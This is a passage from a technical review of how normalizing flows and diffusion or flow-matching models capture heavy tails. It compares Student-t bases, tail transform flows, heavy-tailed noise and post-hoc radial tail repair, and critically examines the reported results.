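Laszkiewicz and colleagues used random projections on 25,000 simulated atmospheric profiles. Each profile has 412 variables, which give temperature, pressure and cloud optical depth (how much light the cloud blocks) at many heights. The researchers trained the same four kinds of spline flow as in the eight-variable benchmark. Because the variables were strongly dependent on one another, the researchers chose the heavy-tailed ones for mTAF by hand, from plots, and deliberately chose many. The test losses below are averages over 25 runs.

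| Base | Test loss | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −2101.91 | 9.44 |
| TAF | −2110.56 | 7.87 |
| gTAF | −2113.48 | 7.93 |
| mTAF | −2121.38 | 10.91 |

The Gaussian base and mTAF differ in loss by 19.5 nats per profile. This is under 1% of the loss, or 0.05 nats per variable, but well above the noise in averages of 25 runs.

They then drew 100 weight vectors, with every weight uniform between 0 and 1, and compared the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of each weighted sum between data and model. All four flows matched the means, but only mTAF matched the standard deviations and the extreme quantiles. The standard deviation of a weighted sum depends on both the variances and the covariances of the variables, so this is some evidence about dependence, but it can't show whether the other flows got the variances or the covariances wrong.

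A hundred projections cover little of a 412-dimensional space. Shifting a model's output in any direction within a 312-dimensional subspace would leave all 100 means unchanged. The projections also resemble one another because their weights are drawn uniformly from positive values, so the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is typically 0.75. Each projection is roughly the sum of all the variables, and the variables with the largest spread dominate that sum.

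Errors in a few variables nearly vanish in a typical projection of all the variables. For example, if 412 variables have equal variances and are independent except for one pair with correlation 0.5, a model that misses this correlation gets the standard deviation of a typical projection wrong by 0.09%.

Projections with positive weights can also miss differences in how extremes occur together in the far tail. In Gupta and Deo's pair of three-factor systems, the probability that a positively weighted sum exceeds a large x is proportional to x^(−2) times the average square of the weighted sum of the direction's coordinates. That average depends only on the coordinates' mean squares and mean products, which are the same in both systems. Every projection with positive weights therefore has the same limiting tail in both, even though the rates of three-way stress differ by 38%. This argument does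 not apply to weights of mixed sign. One can also project small groups of related variables, such as neighbouring heights, or use the smallest of several rank-standardized variables, which is large only when all of them are.

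## Flows built for heavy tails

If a flow's tails are too light because it stretches a Gaussian by a bounded factor, changing either the Gaussian or the stretch should fix them. Some researchers have replaced the Gaussian base with a Student-t, while others have kept the Gaussian and added a final layer steep enough to produce a power law. The experiments mostly support the explanation, but they also show a separate problem, which is that neural networks train badly on heavy-tailed inputs.

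### Student-t base distributions

In the tail-adaptive flow (TAF) of Jaini and colleagues, every base coordinate follows a Student-t distribution with the same degrees of freedom ν, which is trained along with the map. Compared with a standard flow, only the base term of the log density changes, to Σⱼ log t_ν(zⱼ), where t_ν is the Student-t density. Jaini and colleagues restrict ν to values above 1, so the base can't have a tail index of 1 or less.

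They repeated their Real-NVP experiment on Student-t data with α = 2, starting from ν = 30. The tail coefficient was 0.80 for the model's samples, 0.81 for the data and 0.15 for the flow with a Gaussian base. The estimator overestimates the coefficient for both data and model, but the match is still good evidence that the Gaussian base caused the earlier flow's low value. The match was less close on Neal's funnel, which has no power-law tail. The estimate there was 0.63 for the data, and the model's rose from 0.36 with two blocks of layers to 0.56 with three. Depth therefore still affects the tail over the range that a sample covers.

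On five standard benchmarks, the new base changed the average test log-likelihood of a polynomial (SOS) flow by at most 0.04 nats. It raised that of a five-layer affine flow by 0.04 to 0.84 nats.

A single ν can't fit data in which only some variables have heavy tails. The marginally adapted flow (mTAF) of Laszkiewicz and colleagues therefore first estimates each variable's tail index and uses it to set that variable's base distribution. It puts the light-tailed variables first and keeps them light-tailed by not letting them depend on heavy-tailed inputs in any later layer, which gives the matrix of a linear layer a block of zeros in its upper right corner. Heavy-tailed outputs can still depend on light-tailed inputs.

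In principle, this ordering doesn't rule out any joint distribution, because any joint density is the density of the light-tailed variables times the conditional density of the heavy-tailed ones. The generalized version (gTAF) drops the zeros and learns a separate ν for every variable during training. Both designs removed most of the shortfall error on the heavy-tailed variables in the eight-variable benchmark. But a Student-t is symmetric, so neither suits a quantity such as cloud optical depth, which has a heavy upper tail and can't fall below zero.

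### What an outlier does to training

Alexanderson and Henter (2020), in *Robust model training and generalisation with Studentising flows*, recommend a Student-t base even for data without heavy tails. Their argument is about how strongly one observation can pull on the parameters. The base contributes −log b(z) to the loss, and the derivative of this term measures the pull:

- Gaussian base: z
- Student-t base: (ν + 1)z/(ν + z²)

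Under a Gaussian, a point's pull on the fit (the size of the log-density's gradient in z) is 10 at z = 10 and 100 at z = 100. Under a Student-t with ν = 3, the pull peaks at 1.15 near z = 1.7, then falls to 0.39 at z = 10 and 0.04 at z = 100. A gross outlier therefore has little effect on the Student-t flow but may distort the Gaussian flow's whole fit.

In one experiment, training Glow, an image flow, on photographs of faces diverged with a Gaussian base at learning rates of 0.0005 and above. A rate of 0.001 worked with a Student-t base with ν = 50, and also with gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set size. But clipping generally leads to a different fit, because the maximum-likelihood fit is the point where the average gradient is zero, and clipping changes that average.

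In a second experiment, they trained flows on handwritten digits and replaced 1% of the test images with greyscale photographs. The test loss was 1.63 for the Gaussian base, even with clipping, and 1.26 for the Student-t base with ν = 50. On clean test images the losses were close, at 1.16 and 1.13 respectively.

Ignoring outliers is useful when they are errors, but outliers such as floods or market crashes carry most of the information about the tail. A Student-t base with the right ν gives them the correct weight, but if ν is too small, training does little to correct their size. Learning ν does not fully solve this. Alexanderson and Henter warn that a learned ν is not robust to gross outliers, because the derivative of the loss with respect to ν grows like the logarithm of z.

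### Heavy-tailed inputs to a neural network

A Student-t base limits how much an outlier affects the loss, but extreme values still pass through the networks that compute each layer's shift and scale. Hickling and Prangle argue that this makes such flows hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the derivative of the loss by the network's inputs, so heavy-tailed inputs give heavy-tailed gradients.

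A network with one weight w shows how. Let it predict y = x + noise as wx, with squared error as the loss. The gradient is

2(wx − y)x = 2(w − 1)x² − 2x·noise.

If x has tail index α, then x² has tail index α/2, so for α = 2 the expected gradient is infinite unless w is already right. A Student-t base helps because it bounds the derivative of the loss. Near the right weight, though, the gradient is still a bounded random number times x, so it has the same tail index as x, and its variance is infinite for α below 2. Fassina and colleagues' guarantee that maximum likelihood can learn heavy tails applies to the best parameters and doesn't ensure that gradient descent will find them.

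Hickling and Prangle tested this with a regression. The inputs were d independent Student-t variables, and the output was the last input plus standard Gaussian noise, so a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of 1. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 examples and repeated each setting five times. The table gives the median test error.

| Tail index of inputs | ReLU, d = 5 | ReLU, d = 100 | Sigmoid, d = 100 |
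|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (nearly Gaussian) | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 3.41 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 3.45 | 336 | 102,000 |

The network failed badly at copying a single input when the inputs were Cauchy. The size of its error is less informative than it looks, because the largest of 5,000 Cauchy values is typically around 3,000, and missing a single test point by 1,300 is enough to give a mean squared error of 336. The test therefore combines two problems, slow training and poor extrapolation. A sigmoid network's output is bounded, so it can't reproduce an input of 3,000. But flows face both problems, because a layer has to copy extreme values whenever one heavy-tailed variable tracks another.

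### Putting the tail in the last layer

If extreme inputs are the problem, one remedy is to make the data light-tailed before passing them to any network and restore the heavy tail only when sampling.

*COMET Flows* (McDonald, Tan and Luo, 2022) first fits each variable's distribution separately. Between a low and a high quantile, for example the 5th and 95th percentiles, it uses a kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed histogram. Beyond those quantiles it fits generalized Pareto distributions by maximum likelihood, with separate shapes for the lower and upper tails. It then freezes these fits and uses them to convert each variable to a number u between 0 and 1. A logit, log(u/(1 − u)), maps u to the whole real line, and a Real-NVP with a Gaussian base learns how the variables depend on each other.

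COMET also adjusts for variables that move almost exactly together when they are extreme. Such points lie close to a line, and concentrating probability on a line makes the Jacobian grow without bound. During training, COMET adds noise of a random size to the data and gives the networks that size as an input. When sampling, it sets the size to zero.

Hickling and Prangle proved that COMET nevertheless fails to produce a power-law tail. Let z be the flow's output for one variable, and let u be the result of applying the sigmoid, which reverses the logit. For large z, 1 − u ≈ exp(−z), so the generalized Pareto quantile is about exp(λz)/λ, where λ is the fitted shape. If z has a Gaussian tail, this is the exponential of a Gaussian, so the generated variable has a lognormal tail with all moments finite. An exact power law would need z to have an exponential tail. Hickling and Prangle suggest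 using a Laplace base, which has exponential tails.

For one variable with α = 3, an affine flow approximates the logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is 1.81, with a Gaussian of the same standard deviation. The resulting 99% quantile is 12% too low, the 99.9% quantile 35% too low and the 99.99% quantile 56% too low. A more flexible flow can follow the logistic further into the tail, but not indefinitely.

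McDonald and colleagues reported far better likelihoods for their COMET flow than for ordinary flows, but their numbers are hard to trust. On the Power benchmark, COMET's test log-likelihood was about 11.0, while the best flow in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues scored 0.62. McDonald and colleagues themselves say that Power probably lacks heavy tails, so better tail modeling is unlikely to explain the gap. Their synthetic data also include two variables that are exact linear functions of each other. The true density is therefore infinite along a line, and a model can raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating probability ever closer to that line. Hickling and Prangle later found bugs in the COMET code and corrected them for their own comparison.

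### The tail transform flow

Hickling and Prangle's own design, the tail transform flow (TTF), also keeps a Gaussian base and ordinary layers, which they call the body. The last layer applies this function to each variable:

R(z) = μ + σ · (s/λ) · [erfc(|z|/√2)^(−λ) − 1].

Here s is the sign of z, and λ has one value for positive z and another for negative z, so the two tails can differ. The complementary error function, erfc, is a standard function that software can evaluate and differentiate accurately. The formula turns a Gaussian into a generalized Pareto tail as follows:

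1. The quantity erfc(|z|/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian lands further from zero than z did. Call it p. For z = 2 it is 0.0455.
2. If z is itself a draw from a standard Gaussian, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. A generalized Pareto variable with shape λ and scale 1 exceeds y with probability (1 + λy)^(−1/λ). Setting this equal to p and solving gives y = (p^(−λ) − 1)/λ, which is the expression in R.
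4. An evenly spread p therefore produces a generalized Pareto value y. The sign s puts it on the correct side of zero, and μ and σ shift and scale it.

With λ = 1/3 (α = 3), μ = 0 and σ = 1, R maps z = 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 5.4, 18.5, 72 and 358. Training runs the map backwards, so an observation of 1,000,000 enters the body as about 8.5. Computing p directly with erfc avoids a numerical failure. In single precision, computing 1 − p first and subtracting it from 1 would round p to zero once |z| passed about 5.5, and R would become infinite.

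The body can still change the tail index, because its layers can rescale z. Hickling and Prangle prove that if z is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the output's shape is λτ². For λ = 1/3 and τ = 1.2, the shape is 0.48 and the tail index is 2.1. They present this as reassuring because the output has a power-law tail whatever the Gaussian's mean and width. But it also means that fixing λ at a careful estimate does not fix the model's tail index.

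R always makes tails heavy, so a light-tailed variable gets a small λ of 1/1000 instead of an exact Gaussian tail. R also distorts the middle of the distribution, and the rest of the flow has to learn to compensate.

The design doesn't address joint extremes either. R is increasing and acts on each variable separately, so it leaves the tail-dependence coefficient unchanged. If the body behaves like a fixed linear map far from the origin, its outputs there have the same dependence as jointly Gaussian variables, so the coefficient is zero. Hickling and Prangle list tail dependence as future work.

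### Comparison on synthetic data

Hickling and Prangle compared the designs on data with d variables. The first d − 1 were independent Student-t variables with tail index α, and the last was variable d − 1 plus standard Gaussian noise. They ran each setting ten times, with 2,000 training, 1,000 validation and 2,000 test points per run. All the flows had the same spline layer and affine layer. COMET, mTAF and "TTF, fixed" received the true tail indices, while gTAF and plain TTF learned theirs.

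The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per variable on test data, in nats, where lower is better. The top row is the expected score of the true density, calculated from the entropy of the Student-t. A dash means that at least one of the ten runs failed to converge.

| Model | d = 5, α = 30 | d = 5, α = 2 | d = 5, α = 1 | d = 5, α = 0.5 | d = 50, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True density | 1.45 | 1.85 | 2.31 | 3.22 | 2.51 |
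| Gaussian base | 1.46 | 2.01 | – | – | – |
| gTAF | 1.46 | 1.90 | 2.49 | 6.42 | 2.65 |
| mTAF | 1.46 | 1.92 | 2.49 | 4.08 | 2.62 |
| COMET | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.35 | 3.42 | not run |
| TTF | 1.47 | 1.89 | 2.34 | 3.33 | 2.54 |
| TTF, fixed | 1.47 | 1.89 | 2.35 | 3.33 | 2.54 |

For nearly Gaussian data, every design scores about the same, so using a heavy-tailed one when it isn't needed does almost no harm. At α = 2, the Gaussian base is 0.16 nats per variable worse than the true density, and the others are 0.04 to 0.07 worse. The Gaussian's error shows up in the likelihood here because the data have infinite variance. At α = 1, the Gaussian base does not converge reliably.

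Flows with a Student-t base do worse than flows that add the tail in the last layer only when the tails are very heavy. At α = 0.5 the gap is large. All of these flows can have heavy tails, so the gap supports the argument about extreme inputs. gTAF is at a further disadvantage if its ν starts far from 0.5, because mTAF was given the true value.

COMET's tail is not a power law, yet at α = 1 its score is within 0.01 nats of TTF's. Hickling and Prangle suggest that a lognormal and a generalized Pareto distribution look similar over the range that data cover. We therefore can't tell from the likelihoods in the table whether TTF's tail is better than COMET's beyond the sample, and Hickling and Prangle reported no expected shortfall or tail index for either model.

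One of their tests uses variational inference, where the flow is trained by minimizing KL(q‖p) with a formula for the target density instead of samples. They measured the fit by effective sample size rather than held-out likelihood, drawing 10,000 points from the flow and weighting each by the ratio of target to model density. An effective sample size of 75% means the weighted points are about as useful as 7,500 points drawn from the target itself. For 50 variables with α = 1, it was 75% for TTF with the true tail index and 57% with a learned one, but only 8% for gTAF and 2% for mTAF. They also found it hard to improve results on real Bayesian problems, where tails that heavy are rare.

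### Stock returns

For real data, Hickling and Prangle used daily returns of the 100, 200 or 300 most traded S&P 500 stocks. The flows trained on 1,292 days up to September 2017, with 645 more for validation, and the test set was the 1,290 days after that, which include the crash of March 2020. Ten runs per setting gave these results, again in test likelihood:

- TTF with tail indices estimated in advance did best.
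- It clearly beat the version that learned them jointly.
- mTAF beat gTAF, and the advantage of TTF over mTAF was small.

Fitting the tails first has helped in several comparisons, although it made no difference to TTF in the synthetic test. Hickling and Prangle don't know why joint training does worse. One plausible reason is that likelihood provides little signal about the tail parameters, while a separate estimator uses only tail data. But the separate estimates are rough. An estimator that keeps the top 5% of 1,292 days has 65 values, so an estimate of α = 3 has a standard error of about 0.37. Modeling both tails of 300 stocks takes 600 such estimates.

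The two kinds of flow in the comparison also place their trainable linear layer differently. TTF has it just before the tail transform, so each stock keeps its own λ. The Student-t flows have it last, where it mixes heavy-tailed coordinates. Each stock then has the heaviest tail among the coordinates mixed into it, by the tail-dominance theorem of Han and colleagues.

*Lévy-Flow Models* (Drissi, 2026) compares likelihood with expected shortfall on daily S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2025. A spline flow with a Gaussian base and one with a Student-t base (ν fixed at 3) had the same test loss, 1.23, but at the 99% level the Gaussian flow's expected shortfall was 10% too small and the Student-t flow's was 38% too large.

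The 10% error could be noise. With the tail index of 2.5 that Drissi estimated, and at most 65 days beyond the 99% quantile, the data's expected shortfall has a standard error of about 12%. The 38% error is too big to be noise, and part of it probably comes from the scale of the base. The flow leaves values more than 5 standard deviations from zero unchanged, so they occur exactly as often as in the base. That is 1.5% of days for a Student-t with ν = 3 and scale 1, but it would be 0.3% if the base were rescaled to unit variance, as Drissi rescaled the returns.

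Drissi's preferred models use two other bases, the variance gamma and the normal-inverse Gaussian, whose tails fall roughly exponentially and are light by the definition used here. Their expected shortfall was within 4% of the data's, which is unsurprising at the moderate level of 99%. Drissi also reports that the variance gamma base cut the loss from 1.23 to 0.38. That isn't believable in one dimension, because a spline can fit the bulk closely from any of these bases. The most likely explanation is an error in the density calculation.

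### Data with mixed tails

In *Practical Modelling of Mixed-Tailed Data with Normalizing Flows*, Amiri, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) try to model heavy and light tails together without estimating each one beforehand, because they consider tail-index estimates too noisy to build into a model. Their base distribution is a learned mixture of generalized Gaussians, whose densities fall like exp(−|x|^β). A β of 2 gives a Gaussian and a β of 1 a Laplace distribution. Below 1 the tail is heavy, but all moments stay finite, so a Lipschitz flow on this base can't produce a power-law tail.

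They also changed the training. Instead of averaging the gradients in a batch, they take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few huge gradients barely move it. They describe the median as a consistent substitute for the mean, but that holds only if the gradients are distributed symmetrically. Otherwise, as with clipping, the examples that lose influence are mostly the extreme ones.

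Their results show that a flow with a Student-t base can have a very large tail error even when its test loss is similar to that of a flow with a Gaussian base. On Hepmass, a particle-physics data set, a Real-NVP had a test loss of 10.19 with a Student-t base and 10.41 with a Gaussian base, and the difference was well within the standard errors. The average error in expected shortfall was 2.1 billion with the Student-t base, 150 with the Gaussian, and 1.12 with the new method. Amiri and colleagues explain that training can make a learnable tail too heavy or too light. Their training may also have been too short to judge any design fairly. If an iteration is one update, 1,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move each weight by only about 0.01.

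On the eight-variable benchmark with four heavy-tailed marginals, the new method had an area between the log–log curves of 1.53 on those marginals, compared with 2.60 for mTAF, and a shortfall error of 3.8, compared with 4.36 for TAF. The likelihoods are hard to interpret because the paper's table lists the earlier flows' losses with a minus sign, although the original losses were positive. It gives −8.55 for mTAF, −8.69 for TAF and −9.03 for the new method, and marks lower values as better. If the minus sign is an error throughout, the new method has the worst likelihood of the four flows, even though it has the best tails.

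Han and colleagues avoid the mixing of tails by setting the tail index at the end of the flow, as TTF does. Their method, designed for variational inference, passes a mixture of Gaussians through shared layers and then gives each component its own tail transform, with a separate index for each direction along each axis. Since the target's formula is known, they can estimate these indices without tail data, from how fast the log density falls as the log of the distance grows. In density estimation the formula is unknown, so the indices have to be estimated from the few extreme observations.

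## Diffusion and flow-matching models

Diffusion models also begin with Gaussian noise, but they turn it into data through many small steps instead of one invertible map. They are trained to minimize a squared error instead of an exact negative log-likelihood. Flow-matching models are closely related and follow smooth paths from noise to data. Both can get the tails wrong. To address this, some researchers change the noise, and others correct the samples afterwards.

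### Training and its relation to likelihood

Training a diffusion model starts by adding noise to the data. In the simplest version, the noisy value at time t is

X_t = X₀ + √t · Z,

where X₀ is an observation, Z is a standard Gaussian and t runs from 0 to a large horizon T. Let p_t be the density of X_t. The gradient of log p_t is called the score, and it points towards more probable values. Anyone who knew the score at every noise level could run the process backwards, by repeatedly moving a point a little way along the score and adding a little fresh noise. In practice a neural network s(x, t) estimates the score, and sampling starts from a Gaussian with variance T because p_T is unknown.

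The score at x equals −E[Z | X_t = x]/√t, so a network that learns to predict the noise from the noisy value also learns the score. Flow matching instead trains a network to predict the velocity along straight lines from noise values to observations. To generate a sample, a solver follows the predicted velocity from noise to data without adding fresh noise.

To relate the score to likelihood, compare the true reverse process with the model's over a short time dt. Both take a Gaussian step with variance dt, and the means of the two steps differ by e·dt, where e is the error in the score. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, which here is ‖e‖²dt/2. Adding up the steps, and the mismatch at the start, gives

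KL(p₀‖q) ≤ KL(p_T‖N(0, T)) + ½ ∫ E‖s(X_t, t) − ∇ log p_t(X_t)‖² dt, taken over t from 0 to T.

Training the score therefore reduces an upper bound on the divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes. Many models are trained on the squared error in the predicted noise. This error is t times the squared error in the score, so it gives small noise levels less weight than the bound does.

Like likelihood, the bound penalizes a wrong tail only slightly, because the expectation weights each region by its probability. A Pareto tail with index α has score −(α + 1)/x. At x = 100, the score is −0.04 for α = 3 and −0.03 for α = 2, a difference of only 0.01, and a Pareto variable with α = 3 and minimum 1 exceeds 100 on average once in a million draws. For data with a tail index of 2 or below, the first term of the bound is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

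### Where the tail goes wrong

Adding Gaussian noise to heavy-tailed data does not remove the heavy tail, so p_T keeps the tail index of the data. Yu and Yu (2026) point out in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* that the Gaussian used to start sampling is accurate only in the bulk. For example, suppose the data are one-dimensional Student-t with α = 3 and scale one, T is 100, and the network has learned the score perfectly. In one dimension, the deterministic version of the reverse process maps each quantile of p_T to the same quantile of the data. Values above 60 have a probability of 1 in 160,000 under p_T but 1 in a billion under the Gaussian start. Since the process maps 60 to about 56, the model generates values above 56 about 6,000 times too rarely. The error is mild at ordinary levels, where the model generates values above 8.6 once in 740 draws and the true rate is once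 in 620.

A longer horizon moves the problem outward. With T = 10,000, the Gaussian start passes six standard deviations only seven times too rarely.

**The learned score.** The network has few tail examples from which to learn the score. Yu and Yu proved how fast the best possible score estimator can improve with the number of observations n, in the worst case over smooth densities. At a fixed noise level, its mean squared error falls like 1/n, up to logarithms, for exponentially decaying tails, and like n^(−α/(d + α)) for a power law in d dimensions. Halving the error takes about twice as much data in the first case, but about 20 times as much for a power law with α = 3 and d = 10.

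**Early stopping.** Close to t = 0 the score can change abruptly and is hard to estimate, so samplers often stop at a small time t₀ and leave a little noise in the output. This noise has little effect on a heavy tail. When α = 3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the probability of exceeding 10 by about 0.06% of its value. The noise mainly damages fine detail, such as the exact zeros of dry days in a rainfall record.

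The same pattern appears in real data. In *E4GEN*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a standard diffusion model for time series generally matched the overall distribution but missed the tail. A heavy-tailed diffusion model produced a heavier tail but still missed a concentration of extreme values between 0.35 and 0.6 in the data.

### Heavy-tailed noise

If the Gaussian start is the problem, one response is to use noise whose tail is as heavy as the data's. Student-t diffusion (t-EDM, by Pandey and colleagues) replaces Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and trains with a divergence other than KL, which has no convenient formula for Student-t distributions. The noise must have more than two degrees of freedom.

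Denoising Lévy probabilistic models (DLPM, by Shariatian, Simsekli and Durmus) use α-stable noise. A distribution is stable if sums of independent copies have the same shape after rescaling and shifting. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, and every other stable distribution has tail index α < 2 and infinite variance. Stable noise therefore can't match a tail index of 3, which is typical of stock returns.

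Infinite variance also breaks ordinary training, because the expected squared error can be infinite. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks*, avoid this by using the fact that many heavy-tailed variables are Gaussians with a random variance. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random "clock", an increasing path that determines the variance of the noise.
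2. Draw Gaussian noise with that variance.
3. Train the usual flow-matching network, with a few numbers that summarize the clock as an extra input.

Given the clock, the noise is Gaussian and the usual squared-error argument holds. A constant clock gives Gaussian noise, and other clocks give α-stable noise or Student-t noise with any number of degrees of freedom. With the straight paths that Yang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the best velocity depends on the clock only through the variance, so in principle the variance is all the model needs to know about the clock.

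They tested the method on weather maps of the liquid water in a column of air, which has a heavy right tail. The largest gap between the model's and the data's cumulative distributions in the tail was 0.42 with Gaussian noise and between 0.03 and 0.21 with six kinds of heavy-tailed noise. But the kurtosis error varied erratically, at 0.04, 0.47 and 0.06 for stable noise with indices of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, presumably because a fourth moment depends on so few points.

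Yang and colleagues also compared methods on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class has one-hundredth as many images as the most common. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; lower is better. With 500 network evaluations per image, stable noise lowered DLPM's FID from 19.47 to 14.91 and the random-clock model's from 19.04 to 14.99. With 20 evaluations, the best random-clock model had an FID of 16.76 and the best DLPM had 28.55. These gains are evidence about rare classes, not extreme values, since pixel values are bounded.

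*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) keeps the Gaussian noise and transforms the data instead. The method estimates each variable's tail index with Hill's estimator and, if the estimate is below 4, replaces x with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|). A standard flow-matching model then learns the transformed data, and the inverse transform returns its samples to the original scale. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is much easier to produce from Gaussian noise. For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the map from a Gaussian must have a slope of 262 at z = 5, but only 1.7 after the log transform.

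The name refers to the tail gradually becoming lighter on the original scale. As the weight a on the data falls from 1 to 0 along the path, a Pareto variable X with tail index α becomes X^a, which has tail index α/a.

Pachebat tested the method on synthetic data with 10 to 100 variables, 70% of which had power-law tails with indices from 1.5 to 2.5. The median relative error in expected shortfall at the 99% level was between 0.20 and 0.27, compared with 0.49 to 0.73 for the tail transform flow of Hickling and Prangle. The tail transform flow did better on the Gaussian variables and, in 50 or more dimensions, on the directions of joint extremes. Pachebat reports no severe divergences in 2,880 runs, but that depends on the definition of severe. With a tail index of 1.5 and ten variables, 14% of the runs had errors large enough to be classed as catastrophic failures in the paper's own table,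 compared with 8% for a flow with a Student-t base.

The method has the same theoretical flaw as COMET. With a Lipschitz velocity field, its output has a lognormal-like tail instead of a power-law tail.

### Faster starts, harder training

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, argue that heavy-tailed noise can make learning harder. They split the error of a diffusion model into two parts. The initialization error comes from starting at the wrong distribution, and the training error comes from an imperfect network and finite data. They measure both in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Up to constants, their bounds have the form

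- Gaussian noise: T^(−1/2) + training error
- α-stable noise (DLPM): exp(−cT) + T × training error per step

The error in the stable model's starting distribution shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, while the Gaussian model's shrinks slowly. But the stable model's training errors add up over all T steps. To show that this can happen, Cherkaoui and colleagues construct a chain in which each learned step sends a share ε of the probability to a wrong state from which it never returns. After T steps the total error is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, or 12% for ε = 0.1% and T = 128.

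The comparison is weaker evidence about heavy tails than it appears. The exponential start comes from the noise schedule, which shrinks the data as it adds noise and can also be used in a Gaussian model. The factor T arises because the DLPM bound counts discrete steps, whereas the Gaussian bound describes a continuous process. Cherkaoui and colleagues acknowledge both points and describe the result as a mechanism rather than a ranking of actual errors.

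Total variation is also nearly insensitive to errors in the tails. A model that never exceeds the true 99.99% quantile but is otherwise correct has a total variation distance of only 0.0001 from the true distribution. In high dimensions, the bounds are too loose to give useful predictions. With 150 variables, a tail index of 1.7 and the smoothest densities that the theorem covers, the Gaussian training error falls like n^(−0.0004), up to logarithms, so 25,000 examples reduce it by less than 1%.

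The experiments are therefore more informative than the bounds. Cherkaoui and colleagues trained DLPM, t-EDM, a Gaussian diffusion model and a Gaussian flow-matching model with the same network design. They trained them on two synthetic stable distributions with 150 variables and α = 1.7, hourly rainfall at 150 cities in the eastern or western United States, and US wildfire sizes (a single variable). Each training set had 20,000 or 25,000 examples. They tried both a random sampler (DDPM) and a deterministic one (DDIM) for the Gaussian diffusion model.

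Their tail measure is tail coverage error (TCE). For each variable, take a high quantile of the data and compute the share of the data and the share of the model's samples above it. TCE is the absolute log ratio of the two shares, averaged over the variables:

TCE = (1/d) Σ |log[(model's share + 10^−12)/(data's share + 10^−12)]|.

A model whose samples exceed the level half as often as the data in every variable has a TCE of 0.69. If none of the model's samples exceed the level, its TCE depends mostly on the added constant.

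They also ran DLPM and t-EDM with every network weight set to zero, so only the noise and the sampling procedure shaped the output. On the synthetic data, the trained t-EDM barely differed from this control, so its tails came from the noise and training had added almost nothing. DLPM did differ from its control, but its tails were poorly calibrated. The Gaussian models were competitive up to about the 99% quantile on all the data sets, and on the synthetic data they did even better at the 99.99% quantile. On the wildfire data, both heavy-tailed models clearly improved on their controls, so the failures in 150 dimensions may be partly due to too little data.

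A separate test varied the number of training examples. The target was a stable distribution with α = 1.7 in 5, 30 or 50 dimensions, and the models were compared by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples that mostly reflects the bulk. With up to 1,000 examples, the Gaussian model scored better in all three cases. With 10,000, DLPM scored better in 5 and 30 dimensions, but the Gaussian model still scored better in 50.

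To study rare classes, Cherkaoui and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest. They measured how often a classifier confidently assigned generated images to the 20 rarest classes, as a percentage of the rate for real images. The label error is the total variation distance between the predicted class frequencies of real and generated images.

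| Model | Rare classes recovered | Label error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian diffusion, DDPM | 56.3% | 59.4 |
| Gaussian diffusion, DDIM | 46.5% | 56.2 |
| Gaussian flow matching | 21.1% | 64.6 |
| DLPM | 11.3% | 82.4 |
| t-EDM | 5.6% | 80.1 |

This result is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but neither is conclusive. The classifier accepted only 71 real images as rare, so the recovery rates of 56.3% and 5.6% correspond to about 40 and 4 images. Every model here performed poorly, with label errors above 56 points, and the network was a small transformer. FID, on the other hand, can improve without better coverage of the rare classes.

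The design also favors the Gaussian models, because preliminary runs tuned both their noise scale and their learning rate, but only the learning rate of DLPM and t-EDM. Each main model was trained only once, and the results for eastern rainfall were not stable. In this paper, DLPM recovered the rainfall tail much better than the synthetic tails. In a later paper by the same researchers, which used a smaller network, DLPM stayed close to its zero-weight control on rainfall.

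The case for heavy-tailed noise is strongest when there is plenty of data relative to the number of variables. Yang and colleagues' weather test changed only the noise, and every heavy-tailed version beat the Gaussian one in the tail. But the noise alone can produce a good tail score, so it is worth running a zero-weight control before crediting the network.

### Repairing the samples after training

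The later paper is *Radial Tail Repair* (October 2026), in which Cherkaoui and colleagues leave the trained model alone and move its extreme samples. They correct only the radius of each sample, in three steps:

1. **Find the tail.** Choose a threshold u above which radius and direction look independent in both the data and the model's samples.
2. **Fit it.** Above u, estimate a tail index with Hill's estimator for the data (α_d) and the model (α_m), and record the shares of each sample above u (s_d and s_m).
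3. **Rescale.** Replace the radius r of each extreme sample with

r′ = u · (s_d/s_m)^(1/α_d) · (r/u)^(α_m/α_d),

and keep its direction.

This map sends each radius in the model's samples to the radius that the data exceed with the same probability. For example, suppose u = 10, 10% of the data exceed u with α_d = 2, and 8% of the model's samples exceed u with α_m = 4. The model's samples exceed 20 with probability 0.08/2⁴, or 0.5%. The formula moves 20 to 44.7, which the data exceed with the same probability, 0.1/4.47². The correction fades in between u and 1.25u to avoid a jump. It only lengthens samples, so it can't fix a tail that is too heavy.

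The researchers fitted the correction with 5,000 data points and 5,000 model samples, and required at least 300 of them above the threshold. On the synthetic data, the uncorrected Gaussian models were reasonably accurate up to about the 99.99% quantile and produced too few extremes beyond it. The correction recovered much of the missing tail. On the rainfall data, it reduced TCE substantially with almost no change in MMD. MMD rose on one of the synthetic data sets, although the correction did not change the samples below the threshold. On the wildfire data, the fitted Pareto tail was heavier than the real one, so the correction made the largest fires too common.

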